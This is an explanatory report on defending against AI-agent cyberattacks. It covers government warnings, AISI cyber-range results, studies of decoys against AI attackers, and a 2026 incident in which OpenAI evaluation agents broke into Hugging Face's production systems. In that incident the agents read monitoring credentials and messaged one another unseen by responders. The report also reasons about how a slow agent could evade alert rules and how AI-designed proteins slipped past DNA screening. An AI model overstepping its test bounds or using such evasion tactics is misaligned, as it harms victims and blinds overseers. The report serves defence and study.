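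Services that must stay public can limit how many requests each account makes. These limits slow an attacker down but do little against an agent with many accounts. This is presumably why the NCSC's November guidance, as summarized in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, also recommends making it harder to open accounts in bulk.

Phishing-resistant login addresses the weakness used as the main example in section 1. Many companies ask for a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone, but a convincing fake website can collect both. With a passkey, the user has no secret to reveal, because the user's device holds a cryptographic key and uses it only on the website where it was registered. The device has no matching key for a fake site, so even a user who is fooled gives away nothing useful.

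Staff could once learn to spot clumsy phishing messages because good ones took research to write. Engadget's *AI is changing cybersecurity in quick and terrifying ways* reports that phishing now takes little more than copying and pasting. With a passkey the quality of the message hardly matters, so attackers have to look for another way into the account, such as the recovery procedure for people who have lost access. In December 2025 Meta introduced an AI assistant to help with account recovery, and it would attach an attacker's email address to any Instagram account, which made accounts without a second proof of identity very easy to take over. A company that adopts passkeys but leaves an older login method switched on also gives attackers another way in.

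Least privilege means that each account and program can do only what its job requires. It does not prevent break-ins, but it limits the damage, so someone who steals a receptionist's password gets only what a receptionist can see. Permissions tend to pile up as people change jobs. The unneeded ones did limited harm when intruders had to find them by hand, but an AI agent can check every permission.

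Least privilege also matters more than the other controls when a company installs an AI agent that is misaligned. The agent already has an account, so it needs no software flaw or stolen password, and patches and passkeys do not stop it from using that account. Its permissions and the other machines it can reach determine what it can do.

Network segmentation divides a network so that machines in one part can connect to another part only through a few controlled points. An intruder on an office laptop has to get through one of those points to reach, say, the factory's control system. Removing the connection entirely closes that route, but people usually need one to move data. When the parts are connected, segmentation makes the attack longer and gives the defender more places to notice it. How much the extra length helps depends on how reliably the attacker gets through each step.

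### What governments reported in November 2026

The attackers in the November warnings used agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let a language model carry out stages of an intrusion. These frameworks began as legitimate tools for testing an organization's security, and criminals and state-sponsored groups later adopted them. The best known, ARTEX, has no model of its own and works with whichever one the user connects.

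In its November 30 alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson declined to say exactly how many federal agencies were affected, according to Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*. The FBI had warned earlier that month that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, and that people with minimal technical expertise could run them, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

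CISA's main finding was that attackers using the frameworks rely on the same techniques and target the same flaws as before. The frameworks increase speed and scale, so attackers reach more organizations and try a wider variety of routes into each. Britain's NCSC, in its guidance of November 24, similarly attributed the attacks mostly to default or leaked passwords, configuration mistakes, and weak protection of the interfaces that programs use to exchange data.

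CISA urged organizations to take the five measures described above immediately, collect their logs in one protected place, watch for sudden bursts of activity, and rehearse their response. It presented these steps as defense in depth, meaning layers of protection so that one failure does not let the attacker through. Switzerland's agency also recommended regular penetration tests, in which an organization hires people to attack it, and Ireland's recommended decoys, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*.

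This is sensible advice for the attacks the agencies saw. But CISA can describe only incidents that somebody noticed, and people are less likely to notice an agent that works slowly or uses an unknown flaw. The attackers were also not using the strongest models. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on ARTEX installations under attackers' control, especially the inexpensive DeepSeek Flash family. CISA's alert gives no figures for how much any control reduces successful attacks by agents. The case for the controls is that they worked against people who used the same methods more slowly.

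### The 32-step test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones to measure what stronger models can do. The network has about 20 machines in four parts. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

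No model finished the attack until April 2026, when AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the first result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results from May. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) published the comparison.

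| Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first result | Spring | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later result | May | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The two best closed models | July | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 |

The gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview could partly be luck, because ten attempts is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed three times or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six times or more about a quarter of the time. The trend across models is clearer. By July the most capable American models were completing 28.5 steps on average, and Kimi K3 completed 17.

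Kimi K3's single success matters because its developer planned to let anyone download the model. The success came about three months after the first by any model. Before the Kimi test, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had measured the usual lag at four to seven months, close to Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a few months. AISI cautioned that the lag might not hold for the jumps in capability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

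The network lacked much of what a real defender would have, including monitoring and defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. This amounts to setting q, the share of failed attempts that the defender catches, to zero in the formula from the previous section. The network's designers had also built in a route for the attacker to find. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that the test couldn't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

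The results give some idea of how much extra layers help. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, the weaker model's 30% success rate would imply about 96% reliability at each step, and the stronger model's 60% would imply about 98%. Doubling the attack to 64 steps would then cut the weaker model's success rate to 9%, but the stronger model's only to 36%. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps differ widely in difficulty and models often get stuck at a particular one. Still, a defense that works by making attacks longer quickly becomes less effective as agents become more reliable.

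Other testers also found agents weaker once they were inside. The security company Ensign InfoSecurity tested 10 leading models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, and published its results in August. All 10 broke into the test system, which Ensign called a "trivial task", but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently, The Straits Times reported. Least privilege and segmentation are meant to limit attackers at these stages, so controls inside a network may have protected better against the agents of mid-2026 than controls at its edge. However, up to five of the models may not have struggled, and the best models in AISI's July comparison got through most of the attack.

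### A network with stronger defenses

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder target called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security. The simulated company's corporate, management and research systems were separate, administrators had a dedicated workstation, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and the machines ran automated protection software. Nobody deliberately built in a route for the attacker. The models had to take administrative control of the research systems, starting without any login to those systems.

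Expectations for the models were modest. OpenAI had written in the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, released earlier in 2026, that in testing the model could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against hardened targets. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

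AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would win all 12 runs in about one of every twenty sets of 12, so the true success rate could be below 100%, but even 78% would be high against a network that its builders expected to hold.

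Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and cost $429 and took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. AISI observed the models forming hypotheses about the hardened services, running experiments to test them, and building their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier networks. CISA's reassurance that agents use familiar methods may no longer apply to this behavior.

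The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that would normally make the models refuse, and there was no security team to respond. One Windows protection that isolates login secrets was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches issued from September 2026 on. Unlike most real organizations, the company had no real users or cloud services. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking through the outer ones.

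That mistake weakens the result as a test of getting in from outside, but not as a test of what happens once an intruder is inside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. The mistake also illustrates how segmentation fails in practice. Specialists built this network and had a national agency review the design, and the boundary still had a hole, so a busy company with a thousand employees is unlikely to do better.

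AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The claim is about the models' capabilities, which better tools or larger budgets might improve. It doesn't follow that the models would do at least as well against a company with people defending its network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization, and was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. He advised organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to take offline any old systems they can't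 patch or monitor.

### The end of protection by obscurity

Most organizations have never had a skilled attacker study them. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that this has protected them more than they realize. Skilled attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced automated scans that try the same things on every target. A small firm with unusual custom software could be quite insecure and still be safe, because no standard scan fitted its software and no expert would spend a week on it. With cheap computing, an agent can search the custom software, old interfaces and forgotten web addresses of firms that no human expert would have examined. Help Net Security, which reports the argument, adds that such agents currently give up stealth for speed.

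Suppose an intrusion takes $2,000 of an expert's time and succeeds three times in ten. It pays only if success is worth more than about $6,700 to the attacker. If an agent can do the same for $100 of computing, the threshold falls to about $330, and far more organizations become worth attacking. These figures are hypothetical, but real prices are low. According to AISI, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far than the others.

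The sketch leaves out the work and risk of turning access into money, which may still involve people who fear arrest. These obstacles would continue to protect some small firms from criminals. They would do less against a misaligned agent seeking computing power or a place to run, which even a small firm may have. Criminals already steal such resources. According to The Vanguard USA, Amazon described a campaign in which attackers used stolen keys to AI services to run the AI that searched for more keys.

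Roth's argument is still partly a forecast. The NCSC saw attackers exploit default passwords and careless configurations, which an ordinary scan might also find, so attackers seem to study small, unusual systems closely less often so far. Zero Energy is the best evidence that such study is possible, since the strongest models did original research on systems they had not seen before. Obscurity already does little to protect an organization with familiar weaknesses, and it will probably protect one with unfamiliar weaknesses less as such models become cheaper.

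Roth proposes "defensive minimalism", which means reducing what an attacker can reach to the functions people need. Every open connection, plugin, feature, long-lived password and link to a supplier would need a justification, and some services would close. This would be in addition to patching, strong login and offline backups.

Minimalism, or exposing fewer functions, helps much more against a thorough attacker than against a hurried one. Suppose each function a company exposes has a 2% chance of containing a usable flaw. An attacker who tries five functions and moves on finds a flaw about 10% of the time, whether the company exposes 100 functions or 20. An agent that tries all of them finds one about 87% of the time if there are 100 and about 33% of the time if there are 20. A company that judged minimalism by its experience with human attackers would therefore underestimate its benefit.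 However, somebody may have been using each function the company removes, and losing it would hamper the company every day, even if no attack came.

### Which controls remove a route

A control can remove something the attacker needs or make it harder to get. Each of the five controls can remove something needed for some route of attack, but leaves other routes open.

| Control | Route it can remove | What stays open |
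|---|---|---|
| Patching | Attacks through the flaw that the patch repairs | Flaws that nobody has found or reported |
| Fewer exposed services | Direct attacks from the internet on whatever the owner withdraws | Services that must stay public, and the gateway to the rest |
| Phishing-resistant login | Tricking a user out of a password or code | Account recovery and older login methods |
| Least privilege | Using a stolen account for things outside its job | Everything the job allows |
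| Segmentation | Moving between parts that have no connection | Moving through the connections that people need |

Rate limits, bot checks and most layers of configuration only add work for attackers, though that can be enough to stop one who lacks the skill, money or time to continue. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the Zero Energy network, but the next generation got through the same protections with about 15 hours' work. Defenders can't tell from a record of failed attacks whether their protections have removed every route in or only added work.

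Taking services offline and adopting passkeys should stay useful longer, because they close routes of attack that remain closed even as attackers get smarter. But an agent that finds one route closed can look for another. Removing routes therefore helps most when few are left, and no organization that does business over the internet can remove them all.

On the remaining routes, hardening without detection only delays an attack, as in the earlier formula with q at zero. In Zero Energy, the machines had automated protection, but nobody was there to respond to it, so a model whose experiment failed could run another.

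## Detection, decoys and speed of response

In the earlier formula, q measures how many of an AI agent's failed attempts a defender catches. It depends on four steps happening in order, and on the last one happening before the agent reaches its goal.

### From a record to an action

First, computers have to log who signs in, which programs start and which machines connect to each other. Next, a rule or a program has to pick out something suspicious in the logs and raise an alert, for example when one account signs in from two countries within an hour. Then somebody has to judge whether the alert is real and how far the intruder has got. Finally, somebody has to disable an account, cut off a machine or take a whole service offline.

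A failure at any step lets the intruder carry on, so the chances of success at each step multiply. As an invented example, suppose the logs cover 95% of failed attempts, the rules raise an alert for 60% of those, analysts correctly recognize half of these alerts as real, and the response comes in time in 80% of those cases. Then q, the chance that a failed attempt leads to a timely response, is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 23%. Perfect logs would raise q by only about one percentage point, while perfect judgment by the analysts would double it. A company with excellent monitoring software could therefore still catch few intruders.

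Judging which alerts are real is hard mainly because false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day, and ten of them belong to an intruder. A rule that flags 90% of the intruder's events and only 0.1% of the others would raise 9 real alerts a day and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the alerts would be real. An analyst who spent five minutes on each would need 84 hours to check one day's alerts.

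### An hour to decide

Florian Roth, who argued for exposing fewer functions, says that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a working system offline can still take an hour, Help Net Security reports. The delay is often reasonable, because shutting down a payment system or a hospital database does harm of its own, the person on call at night may not have the authority, and the evidence is usually incomplete. Philippa Cogswell of Palo Alto Networks told The Straits Times that security staff have to make critical decisions under extreme time pressure without knowing what the intruder reached, and that many end up exhausted or unable to decide.

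An hour's deliberation matters more when the intruder is fast and the alert comes late. In September, Palo Alto Networks described a case in which a person using a leading AI model got through a company's network in under 10 hours. It estimated that the same attack would have taken several people about two weeks. If the alert comes a tenth of the way through, the defender has more than 12 days left against the people and about 9 hours against the AI, enough in either case to deliberate for an hour. If it comes nine-tenths of the way through, the defender has about 34 hours against the people and one hour against the AI. The fastest intrusions the FBI described took under three hours, so an alert nine-tenths of the way through would leave less than 18 minutes.

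A defender can therefore try to get the alert earlier or act on it faster. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, thinks acting faster is mostly a matter of organization. Its draft briefing draws partly on a private meeting with more than 800 heads of security, some of whom had already suffered attacks by people using agentic frameworks. The obstacles it lists include response teams designed for one incident at a time, approval chains that need a human signature, and purchasing rules too slow to allow a new defense to be adopted within two to four weeks.

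Some defensive actions are safe enough to need no approval. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested one in a small laboratory system that held fake records. He gave the attacking program a valid key, so that only detection could keep it out, and had it try to sign in to a fake login service. The system began refusing the attacker within about 0.3 seconds of that attempt, while a legitimate program went on to complete all 100 of its requests. He measured this only twice, under ideal conditions, but it shows that the technical steps from detection to response can be almost instant when nobody has to approve them.

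The automatic response in that test only blocked one client for 15 minutes. An organization can automate such a step because a mistake does little harm. It can't so easily automate shutting down a factory, and an intruder who knew that an alert would do this might trigger one on purpose. Quick automatic steps work better against an intruder the defender can isolate than against one that has already spread through many accounts.

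### Decoys and the problem of false alarms

A decoy is a fake file, password or machine placed so that touching it raises an alarm. Ordinary staff have no reason to open a file of invented passwords or sign in to a server that does no work, so nearly every alarm deserves attention, and much of the work of telling real alarms from false ones goes away. If a curious employee opens a decoy once a month, it produces one false alarm in the time the rule above produces 30,000.

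Decoys also give defenders evidence about who is attacking. *Say Shibboleth*, a 2026 paper on identifying the models behind attacks, dates the first decoys built for AI agents to late 2024. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, an early project, put deliberately vulnerable servers on the open internet and concluded that criminals were only beginning to adopt AI agents.

Ireland's cybersecurity agency says decoys should work on the agents in use in late 2026 because those agents favor speed over stealth and will probably run into some by accident. But a decoy works only if the intruder fails to recognize it or touches it anyway, and several groups tested both possibilities in 2026.

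### Twenty-one models and the bait

The most widely reported result comes from the American security company Horizon3. Its white paper, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), summarizes a study by company researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton. They showed 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as lists of files and records of web traffic, to 21 AI models from 10 providers. Some lines were harmless, some contained real weaknesses and some were decoys. The models marked which lines they would attack and which looked like traps. The study collected 10,962 answers, or three per model for each snapshot.

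The models marked the decoys for attack 78.5% of the time. The comparison figure for people, 37%, comes from an earlier study in which 47 human attackers answered the same kind of question. The gap held for every type of snapshot:

| Type of snapshot | AI models that took the bait | People who took the bait |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of files | 82% | 42% |
| Web server settings | 87% | 54% |
| Replies from websites | 84% | 36% |
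| Requests to websites | 70% | 30% |
| All | 78.5% | 37% |

Recognizing a decoy did little to help the models avoid it. When a model wrote in its reasoning that something looked like a trap, it still marked the trap for attack 73.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 identified traps in 98% of cases and Llama 4 Maverick in only 10%, but they took the bait at similar rates, 73% and 68%.

In the same study, people who saw a decoy became 22% less likely to go for a real weakness nearby. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of this kind on the models, which tended to mark both the decoy and the weakness. This suggests that a decoy could still reveal an AI intruder without distracting it.

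The models may have marked more decoys than people did partly because they marked more of everything, rather than because they were more gullible. They marked about 2.1 times as many decoys as people did, but also about 1.8 times as many real weaknesses (77.6%, compared with 44% for people). The models faced no penalty for marking a line. In a real network, touching a decoy may end the attack, so an attacker that took this into account would have a reason to be more selective.

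The blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, points out other limits that the researchers acknowledge. The models gave each answer in a single turn, from a fixed prompt, with no tools and no memory of earlier steps. The questions covered only the stage when an attacker looks for a way in. The study measured a model's first reaction to bait, and an agent working through a network over several hours might behave quite differently.

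Horizon3 also has a commercial interest, since it sells software that attacks its customers' networks to find their flaws. In August it announced that it had raised $250 million. According to The Straits Times, its chief executive, Snehal Antani, claimed that well-placed decoys, with a process for reacting to them, can make AI attackers "completely obsolete". At the same briefing he conceded that a capable attacker may still recognize decoys, and he advised companies to keep patching and limiting access.

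### Tests with agents that could act

Ghifiardi, who works independently of any security company, gave AI agents tools and let them attack. In his first trial, a small model faced a server with a real leaked key and several decoys nearby. It found the real key, used it to copy the protected records and never touched a decoy. He ran the trial only once for each of two arrangements of decoys. Still, the result makes sense, because an agent that already has a way in has no need to explore.

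He then put the decoy where the agent had to look. In 60 sessions, he told a model where to find the key and where to use it. The model stole the records in all 20 sessions with the real key and in none of the 20 where he simply removed it. It also failed in all 20 sessions where he replaced the real key with a fake one, but it tried to use the fake key in 19 of them, and the system locked it out. Removing the real key was therefore enough to prevent the theft in these sessions, and the decoy only helped detect the attacker. With 20 sessions for each defense, the true rate of theft under either one could still be as high as 16%.

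These models were very small by current standards, with 4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters, and some of their failures came from incompetence. In another trial, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the fake one, chose it instead and was locked out. This problem may matter more as companies adopt agents of their own, because the case for decoys rests on the assumption that legitimate users won't touch them, and an honest AI agent might. Ghifiardi recommends treating a touch as strong evidence but not proof, and responding in ways that are easy to undo.

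Language models can also make better decoys. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich and Google, had language models imitate 16 web applications and set AI agents to attack them. The agents could report a decoy and leave, but for most combinations of decoy and attacker they recognized it in well under 40% of cases. The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to these decoys, compared with 30.7 to simple scripted ones, so the defender also learned more about the agents.

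Tracebit, which sells decoys, ran its tests in live cloud accounts. It has even more at stake than Horizon3, since its product fails if agents see through it. Tracebit (2026) reports that in one test, a decoy technique raised the average time that GLM, a Chinese model, took to reach its first objective from 4 minutes to about 31. GLM still reached it in all 10 runs. That delay would not cover the hour that Roth describes, but it is far longer than an automatic lockout needs.

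### An agent that expects decoys

Most of these attackers had no special preparation for decoys. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky built traps around weaknesses of language models, such as limited memory, and reported that the traps protected all eleven of their test machines, but their attackers had not been told how to recognize a trap. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) found that agents told the known signs of common decoys identified 97% of them, compared with 19% without that information, and wrongly suspected the real service only 0.7% of the time.

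That seriously weakens off-the-shelf decoys, whose signs are public. It would matter less for a network with many different decoys. If an agent has a 97% chance of recognizing each decoy and has to get past 20, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.97<sup>20</sup>, or about 46%. With 100 decoys it is about 95%. This assumes that the agent's mistakes are independent. If all 100 decoys come from the same product and share one telltale sign, an agent that knows the sign may avoid every one, as with the ten identical sensors in section 2. The calculation also assumes that the agent has to go past all the decoys, and Ghifiardi's first trial shows that it may not.

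Vero and colleagues warn that agents taught to expect decoys may mistake real, vulnerable systems for fake ones and leave them alone. Suspicion can hinder people too. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a study of 130 professional testers in which those who had merely heard that there might be decoys made less progress and worked harder, even when they couldn't tell which systems were fake. hrbrmstr reports that Tracebit tested the same idea on AI agents and found that a warning about decoys sharply reduced their success. That conflicts with Horizon3's finding that a model's suspicion hardly affects what it does, and nobody has yet worked out why. Part of the reason may be that the agents in Tracebit's test acted in a live environment.

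None of these experiments trained a model to avoid decoys. Cordeiro and colleagues changed only the instructions, and the Horizon3 models had no reason to hold back. Penalizing a model in training whenever it touched a decoy would probably close much of the gap between recognizing decoys and avoiding them, because the 73.4% figure suggests that models can already recognize them. An agent might also learn to avoid decoys without anyone intending it, just from training on security tasks that contain them, but this is harder to predict.

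Tracebit hides a short text in a decoy that is meant to trigger the attacking model's built-in safety rules, so that the model stops helping with the attack. According to SecurityBrief UK, a single such text cut the share of runs in which agents gained full administrative control from 57% to 5%, over 152 runs with five leading models. This seems to prevent attacks, which the other decoys did not do. But it works only if the attacking model still has its safety rules. People can strip them from an open-weight model, and developers turn them off to measure what a model can do, as OpenAI did with its cyber safeguards in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

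### Who noticed what in July

We can compare the chain of detection at two organizations in the attack on Hugging Face, because both the victim and the developer of the agents had alerts. The table combines OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and the times in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
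|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff decide that the test can go on | |
| July 5 | After a second alert, staff find an intrusion into an internal system and take it offline | |
| July 7 | Cyber tests resume | |
| July 9 | | First recorded action by the agents, 02:28 UTC |
| July 11–13 | | The agents take over parts of the production systems, and staff cut their network access; last action July 13, 14:14 UTC |
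| July 16 | | The company announces the breach without knowing who did it |
| July 19 | Staff notice suspicious internal activity | |
| July 20 | Staff connect it with the breach | The company learns whose agents they were |
| July 21 | The company announces that its models were responsible | |

At Hugging Face, the first two steps worked. The company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of several signals revealed the intrusion. The date of detection is less clear. The company's notice of Thursday, July 16 puts it earlier that week, but the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, reported that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection on the weekend. Either way, the agents had been active for at least two days by then. They had gained administrative control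 over several groups of machines in under 13 hours, according to Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

Most of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a staff member within minutes on any day, which suggests that this had not always happened before. Starting on a Saturday makes little difference to either side when an attack takes two weeks, but it may decide the outcome when an agent can finish in a day, before staff return on Monday.

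Hugging Face's defenses limited the harm. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seem to relate to the tests they were trying to pass. But the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and copied four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also used passwords and keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally left in public, 14 of them in a single dataset. Anyone could have found and canceled these before the attack.

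The individual steps of the intrusion were familiar. Elastic, which sells detection software, wrote afterwards that its standard rules already covered this kind of behavior, though that is easier to claim after an attack than before one. If Elastic is right, defenders may need faster ways to connect alerts from existing rules more than they need new rules.

OpenAI's response failed when staff misjudged how serious an alert was, three weeks before anyone had to make a quick decision. On June 27, they correctly traced the alert to a test in which agents were using an internal system in unintended ways, and said there was no need to stop it. On July 5, they found that agents had gained administrative control of that system. They shut it down, fixed the flaw and resumed testing two days later. The incident responders didn't know that the agents had been leaving messages for one another, or how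 much that mattered. OpenAI later wrote that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

This mistake may have been easier to make because the intruder was of an unfamiliar kind. Responders who see strange traffic from a test of hacking ability can easily assume it is part of the test. Any company whose own agents routinely do unusual things for legitimate reasons would face the same problem. Faster alerts wouldn't have helped, because the staff had the alert and misjudged it.

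### A week without a culprit

The agents were cut off from Hugging Face on July 13, but according to Axios they were still working inside OpenAI on July 19, when they identified a recently published flaw in a machine that their test environment ran on. They had also read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An intruder with those credentials might be able to tamper with the records that every later step relies on.

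Only OpenAI could have shut the agents down, but nobody there knew there was anything to shut down until a week after the attack ended. According to Willison's timeline, which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the breach on the day of the announcement. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help canceling some Hugging Face credentials it had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them, which made OpenAI realize that the two incidents were the same.

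So attribution came from a chance exchange about credentials between a victim that kept good records and a developer willing to admit what had happened. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the first and second public notices were five days apart. If the agents had run on stolen computing power or an anonymous copy of an open-weight model, no company could have recognized the credentials. Hugging Face would have known that AI agents had attacked it, and perhaps nothing more.

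The scale of the attack took even longer to establish. On August 26, METR, a research institute that tests AI models, reported that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents. A defender who believes there is one intruder may stop looking after blocking it.

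METR's independent analysis, written with Redwood Research, covers only July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI asked the two groups to examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It leaves out the June alert, the decision to let the test continue, and the week before OpenAI recognized its own agents. Detection failed worst in those parts, and the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of them.

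In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, Axios reports.

### What a quieter agent would change

OpenAI describes the attack as a byproduct of these agents' attempts to solve a cybersecurity evaluation. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, and was somewhat cautious, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face said it had to separate real damage from "decoy activity" in its logs, though this need not mean that the agents set out to mislead anybody. There is no sign of a long plan to avoid notice.

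The agents also left many traces. Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, most of them within a single day. An intruder that wanted to stay hidden could work more slowly. Suppose a monitoring system reports any account that takes three suspicious actions in one day, and an attack requires 30. An agent that takes them all in one afternoon is reported at the third. If it spreads them out to one every other day, the attack lasts two months and never triggers the rule. Human spies can work this way too, but few criminals have the patience.

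A slow agent would give up speed, the advantage that most worries security staff in 2026. An hour's delay over a shutdown hardly matters in an attack that lasts two months, so human approval would be practical again. The harder problem would be detection, since there might be no alert to act on. Decoys would then be especially valuable, because a single touch is enough to raise an alert and nobody has to connect it with other events. But an agent with two months could also study each file before opening it.

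## Biodefense: screening, physical steps and protection against any pathogen

An intruder in a computer network can work entirely in software, but anyone who wants to start an epidemic needs a pathogen, and getting one takes materials, equipment and someone to do the physical work. Several different defenses make an epidemic harder to start. DNA suppliers and border officers look for dangers they already know about. Laboratory work is hard enough that most people without training fail at it. Clean air, masks and vaccines can protect people whichever pathogen reaches them and whoever made it.

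Screening works only if defenders know roughly what to look for. The difficulty of laboratory work helps only as long as an attacker can't learn the skills or hire someone who has them. Cleaning the air depends on neither condition, but someone has to pay for it years before anyone knows whether it was necessary.

### Checking orders against known dangers

Biologists usually order long stretches of DNA from a company instead of making them. Under synthesis screening, the company first checks who the customer is and compares the order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If something matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order, according to *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* by Gammack, whose own company makes synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic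 Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists first made poliovirus chemically. In the following years, private groups wrote screening software, which suppliers used voluntarily.

Governments also keep lists of pathogens that only approved laboratories may hold. How well these lists work depends on inspections. American border officers can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, and officials have found unlicensed laboratories by accident.

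Most screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, so it can miss a protein that does the same job with a rather different sequence. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used freely available AI design software to produce altered versions of known dangerous proteins, more than 75,000 according to heise online's *Study*, and ran them through four commercial screening systems, which failed to detect thousands of them.

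The team included people from the screening industry, who wrote fixes and delivered them to suppliers before the paper appeared. GlobalSpec reports that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. The team worked only on computers and nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the altered versions would have worked. Causing an epidemic would also take much more than a harmful protein.

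The fixes are good news about these particular design tools but weaker evidence about future ones. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that suppliers screen for known proteins of concern, and that predicting harmful proteins nobody has yet made is much harder. Screening software therefore needs steady maintenance. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that somebody has to fund the updates, check that they work and make sure suppliers install them.

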